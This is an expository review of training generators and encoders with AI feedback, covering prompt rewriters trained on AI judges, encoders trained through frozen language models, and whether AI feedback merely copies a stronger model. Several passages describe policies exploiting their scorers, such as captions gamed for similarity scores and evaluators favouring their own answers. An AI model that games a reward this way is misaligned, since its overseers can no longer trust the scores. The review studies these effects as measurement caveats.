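On CogVideoX-2B, the score rose by 0.49, of which 0.32 came with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o did almost as well as the fine-tuned model without any special training, so most of the gain came from turning a short query into a longer one. The preference labels added the remaining 0.17, and video labels alone accounted for 0.13 of that. The policy also seems to have learned something from the preference labels that applies to more than one generator, because they still added 0.10 on Open-Sora.

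MonetBench and VisionReward come from the same paper, so this benchmark isn't a fully independent check on labels from VisionReward. The human evaluation is better evidence. Annotators compared videos from CogVideoX-5B for quality, for how well they followed the query, and overall. *VPO* reports a gain in win rate of 37.5% over users' own queries and 14% over CogVideoX's official rewriting method, which uses another language model, GLM-4. The 14% gain is the fairer test of the training, since both methods lengthen the query. Annotators also found that videos followed the query better when the training included text labels.

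The text labels mattered more for safety than for the benchmark score. People rated videos for 200 risky requests and found the version trained only on video labels less safe than the model before preference training. One request described a person falling onto railway tracks and staining them red. With video labels alone, the prompt writer produced a prompt in which a train runs over the person. VisionReward scores video quality, so training on its labels did little to discourage blood in the prompts.

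GPT-4o's ratings of rewrites for another 500 queries show the same pattern. It rated four rewrites (0.8%) unsafe after supervised fine-tuning, ten (2.0%) after training on video labels alone, and three (0.6%) after training on both text and video labels. These counts are small, and GPT-4o had also supplied the text labels, so the human ratings deserve more weight.

*VPO* also compares its method with Diffusion DPO, which trains the video generator itself on preference pairs. VPO's videos won more of the comparisons, and combining the two methods did better than either alone. VisionReward judged the videos, and it may favour prompts trained on its own scores. The results are therefore better evidence that the two kinds of training can complement each other than that changing the prompt is generally better.

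### A prompt writer that judges its own pictures

VPO depends on GPT-4o for one set of labels and VisionReward for the other. A vision-language model can in principle replace both, since it can write a prompt and examine the resulting picture. Yang and colleagues tried this with VILA, an 8-billion-parameter model. VILA wrote eight prompts for each request, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the pictures, and VILA scored them for beauty, likely appeal to people, and relevance to the request. The prompts with the highest and lowest total scores became a pair for DPO. VILA also judged its own assessments of the pictures, and this produced more pairs, meant to improve its judging.

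Before training, VILA correctly predicted which of two pictures people preferred 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on assessments by a larger version of VILA, raised this to 66.1%. The hope was that further training on its own labels would improve VILA as both writer and judge, but it mainly improved the writing, and the first round raised accuracy in judging only to 66.4%. Even the improvement in writing had a modest effect on people's preferences, as twenty volunteers chose pictures from the final model over those from the supervised version about 55% of the time.

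*PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its judge, a frozen copy of the supervised model, writes a short diagnosis of each picture and scores it from 1 to 10 for match with the request, aesthetic quality and human preference. The scores are averages of three attempts. The policy learns from eight prompts per request, with a method close to GRPO.

The reward is designed to stop a beautiful picture from making up for a missing object. Each score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight w, which is 0.5 for the match and 0.25 for each of the others. The weighted shortfall is d = w × (1 − score). The reward then combines two quantities:

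overall closeness = 1 − (length of the vector of shortfalls / length of the vector of weights)

weakest point = 1 − (largest shortfall / largest weight)

reward = α × overall closeness + (1 − α) × weakest point

Suppose a request mentions a red kite and a dog. Picture A shows both, is moderately attractive, and scores 0.8 on all three criteria. Picture B is beautiful but has no dog, so it scores 0.6 for the match and 1.0 on the other two. A plain weighted average gives both pictures 0.8. In the formulas above, A gets 0.8 on both quantities, while B gets 0.67 for overall closeness and 0.6 for its weakest point. With α at 0.5, B's reward is 0.64, compared with 0.8 for A.

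With this reward, the trained system scored 91.4 on TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions about a picture to check it against the request. With a weighted average, it scored 88.1. The aesthetic and preference scores were almost unchanged.

The benefit of self-rewarding is less clear. These are the results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 when the model rewrites a request without first seeing a picture:

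| Automatic measure | User's prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (predicted preference) | 0.989 | 1.195 | 1.201 | 1.218 |
| PickScore (predicted preference) | 21.22 | 21.13 | 22.15 | 22.46 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.11 | 6.14 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| CLIPScore (match with the request) | 0.282 | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.291 |

On ImageReward, the untrained model's rewrites accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the self-rewarding stage added only 0.017. That stage helped more with the aesthetic score, where it supplied over half of the total gain, and with the match to the request, which supervised fine-tuning alone had left slightly below its starting point.

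All these numbers come from AI scorers that are not independent of the training. The judge learned its preference scores by imitating an average of ImageReward, PickScore and a third model, HPSv2, and Tang and colleagues then tested the prompt writer with the same three models. A higher score shows that the writer learned what those models score highly. A human comparison, like those for VPO and BeautifulPrompt, would be needed to show that people prefer the results too.

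PRISM can also work in two passes at inference time. It generates an image from the original request, diagnoses what is wrong, and writes a new prompt to fix it. Each request requires generating two images and calling the vision-language model once.

### Small models need the training most

Companies often have a large proprietary model rewrite users' prompts, which adds cost and delay to every picture. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *APE* whether a much smaller model could do the job. Without training, the smallest one, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, lowered the score on HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences, from 0.300 with users' own prompts to 0.280. Training it with GRPO, using HPSv2.1 as the reward, raised the score to 0.323 without any change to the image generator.

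That result used the same model for training and testing. When Huang and colleagues trained on a combination of three scores, the small model also raised the score on ImageReward, which was not one of the three, from 1.06 with users' prompts to 1.19. A larger prompt-writing model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 1.04, which was better than before its training but slightly below the score with users' prompts.

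For complicated requests, Huang and colleagues divide the work. A router decides which aspects need more detail, such as the lighting or the background. Other copies of the model write about those aspects, and a composer joins the pieces into one prompt. The models first learn from 10,000 examples by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then from rewards for the finished pictures. On short requests from a benchmark called UniGenBench, with a 4-billion-parameter writer, the score rose as follows:

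- 0.693 with the user's own prompt
- 0.722 with one rewrite by the untrained model
- 0.772 with the work divided but no training
- 0.823 after supervised fine-tuning
- 0.836 after reinforcement learning

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.750 when it followed the same steps for the same generator. As in VPO and on PRISM's ImageReward measure, the stage that learns from judged outputs contributed the smaller share of the gain. Reinforcement learning lasted only 30 steps here, so this doesn't show how much it could add with more training. The scores are again automatic. The trained writer also helps less when the request is already detailed. With the generator Qwen-Image-2512, it raised the score on long requests only from 0.887 to 0.892, and a smaller trained writer lowered the score.

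### When the rewrite changes the request

Without training, a model sometimes rewrites a prompt incorrectly. Given a request for a tennis racket underneath a traffic light, one of Huang and colleagues' small models placed the racket directly above the light. After GRPO training, it placed the racket below. When another user wanted to remove a tiger from a photograph, the untrained model wrote an instruction to remove the tiger while keeping its face and fur intact. A judge that compares the result with the original request can catch such errors, and training on its labels makes them less likely.

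Other changes are harder to classify. The request "a person hugging" doesn't specify who is hugging whom, what they look like or where they are. VPO's version adds an auburn-haired woman in a blue sweater and a man in a green flannel shirt. The user asked for neither, but any video of a hug has to show somebody, and the generator will fill in any details missing from the prompt.

In PRISM, part of the training encourages such additions. Tang and colleagues took detailed prompts written by people and removed details, so that three red apples on the left of a wooden table became "apples on a table". The model then learned to restore the long version from the short one. The judge's training scores also depended on how well pictures made from the short prompt matched the long one, so a picture of two green apples could lose points even though it fit the short prompt. This teaches the model which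 details people often want, but a user who types "apples on a table" may not want three red ones.

The judge's preferences can also change a picture's mood. One user asked PRISM for a humanlike bag of trash. The diagnosis of the first picture listed creepiness and a lack of charm as faults, and the new prompt specified a friendly, smiling bag. Anyone who wanted something creepy would have to notice the change and reverse it. A developer who trains a prompt writer on one judge's preferences applies them to every user, including those who want something else.

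VPO deliberately changes what some prompts describe, because it puts safety ahead of accuracy. When a user described a hospital room with exposed wounds and blood on the floor, it wrote a prompt about calm, compassionate staff in a clean ward. The resulting video is harmless but doesn't show the scene the user described, and the user can tell why only if the service shows the rewritten prompt.

CLIP scores give a rough idea of how far a picture has moved from the request. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the CLIP score fell from 0.27 with the original prompt to 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.24 after DPO, while the aesthetic score kept rising. When they removed relevance from the judge's criteria, the CLIP score fell to 0.22. But harmless details can also lower the score, because a picture with a richer background matches a short caption less closely. A direct check for contradictions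 and omissions, like the one GPT-4o performs in VPO, is more informative.

Some prompts are best left unchanged. Huang and colleagues found this in photo editing, where many instructions are already clear. With the generator FLUX.2-klein-4B, an untrained model that rewrote every instruction in several steps improved the extraction of objects from their backgrounds, but it scored 3.36 for removing objects, compared with 3.52 for the user's own words. Training, together with letting the router leave an instruction alone, raised the removal score to 4.19 and kept the improvement in extraction. VPO's MonetBench score stayed between 4.15 and 4.18 over four passes of rewriting, which suggests that its policy had learned to leave a good prompt mostly as it was.

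### What better wording cannot fix

A prompt can only bring out abilities that the generator already has. Deganutti and colleagues' work on graphic design suggests where that limit lies. Their prompt writer turns the specification of a poster or advertisement, including its text, colours and layout, into a prompt for a frozen generator. The reward averages several measurements of the result, including whether software can read the lettering, how closely the colours match, and whether the picture has the right number of elements.

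With an older generator, FLUX.1, training the prompt writer raised the combined score from 0.398 to 0.559. Switching to the newer FLUX.2 without training the writer gave almost the same score, 0.560. Training the writer with FLUX.2 raised the score further, to 0.647. The score uses the same measurements as the training reward, but some of them, such as the colour comparison, don't depend on an AI model's preference labels.

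The lettering scores show the limit more clearly. Training the prompt raised the accuracy of the text in FLUX.1's designs from 0.446 to 0.643, still well below the 0.870 that FLUX.2 reached without it. The same training left text accuracy unchanged with FLUX.2. Wording can apparently help a weak generator spell more reliably, perhaps by making the required text clearer, but it does not make that generator good at rendering text.

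A separate test measured whether the finished design conveyed its intended message. A vision-language model described each design's purpose, audience and tone, and GPT-5.5 compared the description with the original brief. Training the prompt writer moved the score for FLUX.1 from 52.5 to 52.7, while switching to FLUX.2 raised it to 65.0. With FLUX.2, training lowered the score to 61.6, even though the reward went up. The drop may be partly noise because the test used only 100 designs, but the reward also did not directly measure whether the message came across.

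Deganutti and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of the generators, which made both of them worse. This is weak evidence against training generators in general, because they fed the generators raw layout data instead of the ordinary sentences these models normally take, and they blame the poor result partly on that mismatch. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports a much better outcome from Flow-GRPO, which trains the generator with rewards for its finished pictures and raised the accuracy of written characters from 59% to 92%. This method needs more computation, because each picture takes dozens or even hundreds of steps to produce and the training has to work through them.

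A developer who controls both the prompt writer and the generator can train them together, as PromptRL does. The writer can then learn which wordings suit the generator while the generator learns to draw what it previously could not. In *VPO*, prompt training and Diffusion DPO worked better together, which is a reason to expect joint training to help. But joint training is more expensive than training the prompt writer alone and can't be used with closed generators, and people may no longer be able to trace a change in the pictures to a sentence they can read.

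## The case for training the encoder that feeds a language model

A prompt writer has to express everything in words, while an encoder gives the language model vectors. Vectors can carry detail that a short prompt would leave out, and training can adjust them in tiny steps. But there is much less evidence for training encoders on AI preferences than for training prompt writers on them. Researchers have trained an encoder through a frozen language model using an AI's similarity scores, and have shown that preference pairs improve encoders, but they have rarely combined an AI judge's labels with training aimed at the encoder.

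### How vectors enter a language model

A language model first replaces each token of its input with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers. All later calculations use these vectors, so an encoder can supply extra vectors that aren't in the table, as long as they have the right length. For example, an encoder might turn a photograph of a dog on a beach into ten vectors. GPT-2 would receive these, followed by the vectors for the prompt "caption:", and predict the next token as usual.

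Suppose GPT-2 gives "dog" a probability of 0.02 as the next word, and training should make it likelier. Every step from the input vectors to that probability is a smooth calculation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, can therefore measure how the probability would change if any number in the ten vectors rose slightly. It then traces the effect one stage further, to the encoder's parameters:

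effect of a parameter on the output = effect of the vectors on the output × effect of the parameter on the vectors

The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the encoder. The calculation uses GPT-2's parameters, but the update changes only the encoder's.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, 2021) trained an image encoder this way on about three million captioned pictures, while keeping a language model with 7 billion parameters fixed. Their system, Frozen, correctly answered 29.5% of questions about pictures without training on such questions, compared with 24.0% when they also trained the language model.

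### ESPER: learning from a similarity score

Frozen needed a caption for every training picture. In ESPER, Yu and colleagues removed that requirement by having GPT-2 write the captions and CLIP score them. CLIP first turns the picture into a single vector. A small network with two layers, the only part of the captioning system that training changes, expands this into the ten vectors that GPT-2 receives. GPT-2 then samples a caption, and CLIP turns the caption into a vector too. The reward depends on the cosine similarity between CLIP's two vectors, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction:

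matching reward = 50 × cosine similarity − 10

A caption with a similarity of 0.20 gets a reward of 0, one with 0.24 gets 2, and one with 0.16 gets −2. Yu and colleagues chose the two constants to keep the rewards centred near zero, with a spread of about 1.

Like a written prompt, a caption is made of separate words, so the gradient of CLIP's score can't pass directly through it. Yu and colleagues therefore used PPO, a policy-gradient method that needs only the score. If a caption scores higher than a second network predicted, PPO makes its words more likely, and if it scores lower, less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change these probabilities. Since GPT-2 is frozen, training can change the probabilities only through the ten vectors.

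Freezing GPT-2 doesn't guarantee sensible captions, because unusual input vectors can still lead it to produce nonsense. If a jumble of matching nouns gets a high similarity score, the encoder can learn to produce vectors that bring it about. ESPER's total reward includes three further terms to prevent this:

- A KL penalty discourages captions that GPT-2 would be unlikely to write without the picture.
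- Another penalty applies to any token whose negative log-probability in a text-only model exceeds 70 divided by the caption's length. For a caption of 20 tokens the limit is 3.5, so it affects tokens with a probability below about 3%.
- A repetition penalty counts repeated single tokens, pairs and triples. If each word is one token, "a dog a dog a dog" contains four repeated tokens, three repeated pairs and two repeated triples.

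Yu and colleagues trained ESPER on photographs from the COCO collection without matching them to their captions. They measured the results with CIDEr, which scores a caption by its overlap with human captions and gives more weight to rarer phrases.

| System | Training on matched pictures and captions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER with plain GPT-2 | No | 29.1 |
| CLIP guiding GPT-2 as it writes | No | 34.5 |
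| Best earlier method | No | 63.6 |
| ESPER with GPT-2 tuned on caption text | No | 78.2 |
| The same kind of encoder, trained on matched captions | Yes | 94.4 |

Much of ESPER's CIDEr score of 78.2 comes from fine-tuning GPT-2. Before freezing the model, Yu and colleagues trained it on text in several styles, including COCO captions without their pictures. Without that step, ESPER scored only 29.1, largely because CIDEr scores captions higher when they are phrased like COCO's. The comparison with the best earlier method is still reasonable, since that method also learned from captions that weren't matched to pictures.

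The system in the second row is a better test of what training the encoder adds, because it used the same tuned GPT-2 and also relied on CLIP. It used CLIP to guide the choice of words for each new picture, whereas ESPER used CLIP to train an encoder in advance. Its score was less than half of ESPER's, and it took 65 seconds per picture, compared with 0.65 for ESPER. Human raters also found ESPER's text more relevant to the picture in all six writing styles compared.

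Since GPT-2 could still write in different styles, the same encoder could support a news item, a story or a blog post about one photograph. On a test of five such styles, ESPER scored 18.4 on CIDEr, and 12.8 with plain GPT-2. An encoder trained on matched COCO captions scored 7.2. But the style could also make the text contradict the picture. For a photograph of a monk with an umbrella under a clear sky, ESPER's plain caption described clear weather, while its blog post described a walk in the rain.

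With sound, ESPER scored only 9.54, modestly above the best baseline's 7.07. The 9.54 isn't directly comparable with 78.2 because the recordings and reference captions come from a different collection. Yu and colleagues link the weak result to the scorer, Wav2CLIP, which learned from a fairly small set of sounds labelled by category, whereas CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures.

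The reward in ESPER is a similarity score from CLIP, not a preference label. It measures how well a caption matches a picture rather than how useful or well written the caption is. CLIP's vector is also the only information about the picture that the encoder receives. If that vector omits the colour of an umbrella, the encoder can't pass the colour on to GPT-2, and the reward can't penalize a caption that gets it wrong.

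### What preference pairs do to an encoder

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, examined how preference training changes the encoder inside a vision-language model. Their models combined an encoder from the SigLIP 2 family, a Qwen2.5 language model, and a two-layer projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the right length for the language model. They first trained each model on about 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs and another with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the preferred answers from the same pairs. Both methods updated all three parts.

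Song and colleagues then detached the encoder and projector and trained a simple classifier on their output. In one test, the classifier named the object in 50.5% of pictures when the encoder had been trained with DPO and 48.5% when it had been trained with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the language model mattered more. After DPO, an encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher than one trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model passed back a more informative gradient.

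DPO's advantage may come from the structure of the pairs. In one pair, both answers begin by confirming in the same words that a window has curtains, then one describes a floral design and the other calls the curtains white. The shared opening has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and only the words after the split affect training. Supervised fine-tuning also trains on the opening, which a language model could often guess without the picture. Song and colleagues mapped the gradients that reached the encoder and found that DPO's were concentrated on the parts of the picture relevant to the question, while those from supervised fine-tuning were more scattered. *P²-DPO* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument, that the parameters handling vision get a stronger signal when the two answers differ in how much they draw on the picture.

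These preference pairs came from automatic methods, not an AI judge. Song and colleagues took them from a later version of a collection that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built in two ways in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. For questions with known answers, a model attempted each question several times, and a correct attempt became the preferred example and an incorrect one the rejected example. For open questions, the model's full answer was the preferred example. To make the rejected example, Wang and colleagues cut that answer in half and had the model finish it without the picture, assuming the new ending would contain more hallucinations. This second method produces pairs with the same opening, but nobody checks whether the preferred answer is better.

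### PIVOT

Song and colleagues turned their finding into PIVOT, a method for improving existing encoders. They attach an encoder to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and train the whole system, first on supervised examples and then with DPO. Next they detach the encoder, freeze it, and connect it to a fresh language model, which they train to use its output. This final stage reverses the arrangement in ESPER, which trains an encoder to suit a frozen language model.

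The table gives average scores on 16 visual question-answering tests. Only the encoder differs in origin, and the new language model always has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Encoder | Parameters | Original | Supervised training only | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1 | 400 million | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 400 million | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2, larger | 1 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

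With PIVOT, the smaller SigLIP 2 encoder scored 55.6, beating the original encoder with 2.5 times as many parameters. But supervised training alone raised it to 54.6, already enough to beat the larger one, and DPO contributed only 1.0 of the 3.2 points gained. The procedure takes 18 hours on eight H100 processors, less than 1% of the computing originally used to train such encoders.

DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning also depends on the data. When Song and colleagues limited the preferred answers to fewer than 30 words, which suits supervised fine-tuning better, DPO's lead in a comparison of whole vision-language models shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8. In another test of whole models, increasing the number of preference pairs from 20,000 to 60,000 raised the average score from 61.0 to 61.4, but using 150,000 pairs lowered it to 54.7. Song and colleagues kept the other training settings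 fixed and suggest that adjusting them could reduce the drop.

### Encoders trained on an AI judge's labels

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) uses an AI judge. The policy, LLaVA 1.5 7B, describes a photograph eight times, and an image generator makes a new picture from each description. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. An object that recurs is probably in the photograph. The policy then writes eight more descriptions with this list as a guide, and the judge picks the ones that match the photograph best and worst.

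Nam and Jeong used the resulting 7,000 preference pairs to train the language model, the projector and the encoder together with DPO, setting the encoder's learning rate to one-tenth of the others'. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 51.3% to 4.0%. The encoder improved only slightly. With eight labelled examples per category, a simple classifier using its output identified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, up from 59.3%. In a test of labelling the regions of a picture, the score rose from 34.7 to 35.9.

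The language model changed too, so the fall in hallucinations can't be credited to the encoder. The tests of the encoder compared it only with its original version, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning might have produced the same small gains. Nam and Jeong caution that the pairs may carry over biases from the judge and the image generator.

An experiment that isolates the encoder would be easy to set up. A frozen language model could write two captions from the encoder's vectors, a judge could choose the better one, and DPO could update only the encoder. The loss would be the same as in ordinary DPO, but training could change the captions' probabilities only by changing the vectors. Little or no published work from 2026 appears to do this with an AI judge's labels.

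Many researchers instead freeze the encoder during reinforcement learning. *ASTERISM* (2026) freezes the encoder and projector in all three of the vision-language models it trains, and *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) does so in nearly every run. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether to freeze or train encoders in multimodal language models. Freezing the encoder saves computation, but training the language model can't recover details the encoder has discarded.

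### Vectors compared with written prompts

A ten-token written prompt is ten choices from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Ten vectors contain 7,680 continuous numbers, so they can represent a shade between red and orange or the exact tilt of a head. But ESPER computes all ten vectors from a single CLIP vector of 512 numbers, so they can't contain more information about the picture than that vector does.

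People can read a rewritten prompt, but not these vectors. When the blog post ESPER generated described the monk as being in the rain, nobody could tell by inspecting the ten vectors whether they indicated rain or GPT-2 had inferred it from the umbrella. A developer can only test such explanations indirectly, for instance by changing the picture and checking whether the text changes.

Vectors also depend on the model that receives them, whereas the same written prompt can work with several generators. ESPER's vectors fit the GPT-2 model it was trained with, and a language model that uses vectors of a different length can't accept them.

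In PIVOT, Song and colleagues reused a trained encoder with a different language model by keeping the encoder and the first layer of the projector and training a new second layer. This worked better than keeping both projector layers or neither. An encoder trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter model also raised the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 49.0 to 50.6. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so this result doesn't test transfer between families.

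Fitting an encoder closely to one language model can be an advantage. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder trained from scratch with an existing language model did better than a ready-made encoder, mainly on questions about charts, written text and visual detail. The two encoders performed equally well when the language model was also trained from scratch. The proposed explanation is that the new encoder learned features suited to the existing language model from the start, whereas the language model had to learn to use the ready-made encoder's features.

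## The objection that AI feedback mainly copies a stronger model

Developers often pick a judge that is more capable than the policy, but they could instead have the stronger model write good outputs and train the policy to reproduce them. If that works just as well, preference labels add little, and much of RLAIF's apparent benefit comes from copying the stronger model indirectly. Sharma and colleagues tested this on text and found that direct copying matched or beat AI feedback for every base model they tried. Their result is harder to apply to speech and images, where the judge often can't produce the kind of output the policy has to learn.

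### Teacher, critic and evaluator

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three jobs for a strong language model. A teacher writes answers for the policy to imitate. A critic chooses the better of two answers for training, as a judge does in RLAIF. An evaluator also chooses between answers, but only to measure how good a finished model is.

In many open-source projects of the time, GPT-3.5 was the teacher and the more capable GPT-4 was the critic. The policy first imitated GPT-3.5's answers, then improved when it trained on GPT-4's preferences. This could be because preference labels teach something that imitation can't, or only because they repair the damage done by weak examples.

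To find out, Sharma and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed what the policy learned from. They used about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. They trained each base model in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions
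- supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions
- supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%

Using only 10% of the instructions for the examples probably didn't handicap feedback much, because supervised fine-tuning of Llama 7B on 10% worked nearly as well as on the full set. The researchers also used the kind of preference pair that helped feedback most, with one answer from the teacher and one from the policy. These pairs trained better models than the usual pairs of two answers from the policy.

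The test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an evaluator compares the tested model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The tested model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt for the critic and the evaluator, so the evaluator judged the feedback-trained policies by the same preferences they had learned from.

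### What happened when GPT-4 wrote the examples

For models already trained on GPT-3.5's examples, further training on GPT-4's feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. Yet supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat training on its feedback for every base model. The same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4 as critic, evaluator and teacher.

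Sharma and colleagues then used GPT-4 both to write the initial examples and to label the pairs. The policies started out much better, but feedback now added little or nothing beyond supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers. When Claude did both jobs for Llama 7B, the policy trained on feedback did worse than the one trained only to imitate Claude. Feedback helped mainly when the model labelling the pairs was better than the model that wrote the examples.

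These experiments used DPO. In a smaller test on Mistral with PPO, feedback raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Sharma and colleagues think their limited computing budget may explain the difference, so the PPO result is weak evidence about what online training can do.

A larger concern is that no people rated the answers. Sharma and colleagues expected that using the same model as critic and evaluator would favour training on feedback, which makes the success of imitation more surprising. But an evaluator may also favour answers that resemble its own, which would help a policy that had copied them. *VLFeedback* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, raises this possibility for GPT-4V. GPT-4V rated 12 models, including itself, and gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5 and the next best model's 3.95. These ratings can't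 show whether GPT-4V favoured its own answers or gave the best ones.

### Why imitation can win

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses one of 100 actions and receives a reward. Each action stands for a possible answer, and the actions are ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

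One copy of the student imitates 500,000 actions sampled from the teacher. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, in which the action with the higher true reward is always labelled as preferred. A Bradley–Terry reward model is fitted to those labels. As in the derivation of DPO, the new policy then multiplies the student's old probability for each action by e^(learned reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

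Here β is 0.1. Suppose the student initially chooses a mediocre action 1,000 times as often as an excellent one, and the excellent action's learned reward is 0.3 higher. Training multiplies the excellent action's relative probability by e³, or about 20, so the student still chooses the mediocre action about 50 times as often. Imitation avoids this problem because the teacher's samples contain plenty of good actions. The imitating policy chooses a wider range of actions, including some poor ones, but its average reward is higher.

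Lowering β to 0.05 would raise the multiplier to about 400, but it would also magnify errors in the learned reward, which is least reliable for actions that the student rarely samples. However, training on feedback can outperform imitating the teacher's whole range if the student already chooses some actions above the 80th percentile, because feedback can make those actions common.

The bandit fits the comparison between GPT-4's answers and GPT-4's feedback on weaker ones. It explains less about the experiment in which GPT-4 both wrote answers and gave the feedback, because every preference pair included a GPT-4 answer, so the data did not lack good answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models themselves may be the limit. In their tests, win rates depended far more on the base model than on which model's answers the critic had compared. Llama 7B reached 45.0% when trained on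 pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% on pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's.

### Where there is nothing better to copy

The objection is weakest when the judge is no stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues improved a summarizer using a judge of the same size, but copying the judge might still explain the gain. The summarizer had learned from Reddit users' summaries, which raters liked much less than the ones it wrote after training on the judge's preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own summaries might have improved it as much. Their test on helpful dialogue is stronger evidence against the objection, because the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Imitating the judge's ordinary answers would have taught the policy only what it already did, yet people preferred the trained version.

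Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their finding to human feedback, which has a good record of improving on supervised fine-tuning. A person may write a short, careless answer when asked for an example but still recognize a detailed, insightful one. Comparing answers is also less work for a person than writing one. For a language model, comparing can be more work than writing, because a critic has to process the request and both answers before giving a label. A developer who pays for a strong model might therefore get more from its answers than from its preferences.

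Their claim covers only the usual recipe, in which AI labels replace human ones and nothing else changes. They expect AI feedback to be more useful if the pairs include good enough answers and the labels are accurate. They also note that it can serve aims other than following instructions, such as safety.

### Imitation on the student's own answers

Sharma and colleagues compared two extremes. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns from text that another model wrote, and in the usual form of RLAIF, it learns from labels on its own text. On-policy distillation, which falls between the two, has since become common. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did (0.6 against 0.2, for example), and less likely if the teacher gives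 it a lower one.

On-policy distillation is still imitation, but the student gets corrections on its own answers, and on every token instead of once per answer. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes the method as often better than both ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning. In its own experiments on mathematics and programming, giving more weight to the reward from the teacher consistently improved on the standard method.

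A teacher's value in this kind of training depends on more than how good its answers are, which complicates the explanation that Sharma and colleagues give. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares two teachers for mathematics, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion that had undergone extra reinforcement learning. The smaller teacher helped the student even when training used only problems that this teacher got wrong. The larger one, trained by the same recipe as the student, didn't help even on problems that it always solved.

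Imitation can also mislead the student model. Suppose a teacher starts a proof with a clever substitution and knows how to finish from there, but the student copies that step and gets stuck. The student would have done better with a plainer method. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that this conflict between imitation and success can persist even when training also rewards success. Adding imitation to that reward need not make the student more successful, even if the teacher succeeds more often than the student. The paper proposes following the teacher's choices only as far as they help the current student, and this method beat the usual distillation and reinforcement learning methods.

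A teacher model is most useful when the student never succeeds. In GRPO, if every answer in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) uses the teacher's guidance for these groups. It also criticizes supervised fine-tuning for giving every token the teacher writes the same positive credit, whether or not it contributed to a good answer.

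Much of this research uses problems with checkable answers, so the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from an AI judge's opinion. It shows that imitation and learning from rewards have different strengths, but it doesn't directly repeat the comparison between training on a model's answers and training on the same model's preferences.

### When the judge can't produce the output

A text-only judge can't supply speech for the model being trained to copy. Lin and colleagues trained their speech model, TWIST, on ratings from Mistral 7B, a text-only model. To test the objection in this case, a developer would have Mistral write a continuation of each transcript, voice it with a speech synthesizer, convert the recording into TWIST's speech tokens, and train TWIST to reproduce them. Lin and colleagues' control, further next-token training on the audiobooks, rules out extra training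 as the explanation but doesn't include anything Mistral wrote.

This control would test more than copying the judge, because the result would also depend on the synthesizer. If all the examples had the same calm voice, TWIST might learn that voice along with the better content. Preference labels on TWIST's own recordings avoid this, since the preferred and rejected recordings both use voices that TWIST already produces.

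*Slamming* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It trains a speech model with DPO on 47,000 pairs built from SWAG, a collection of sentences with correct and incorrect continuations. The correct continuation is preferred and a randomly chosen incorrect one is rejected, so no AI judge is involved. At least 30 minutes of this training improved every measure compared with no DPO, although giving it a larger share of the computing budget could make the model worse. A speech model can therefore benefit from preference pairs whose good examples come from outside the policy. But because the baseline had no preference training, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the correct continuation and how much from contrasting it with an incorrect one.

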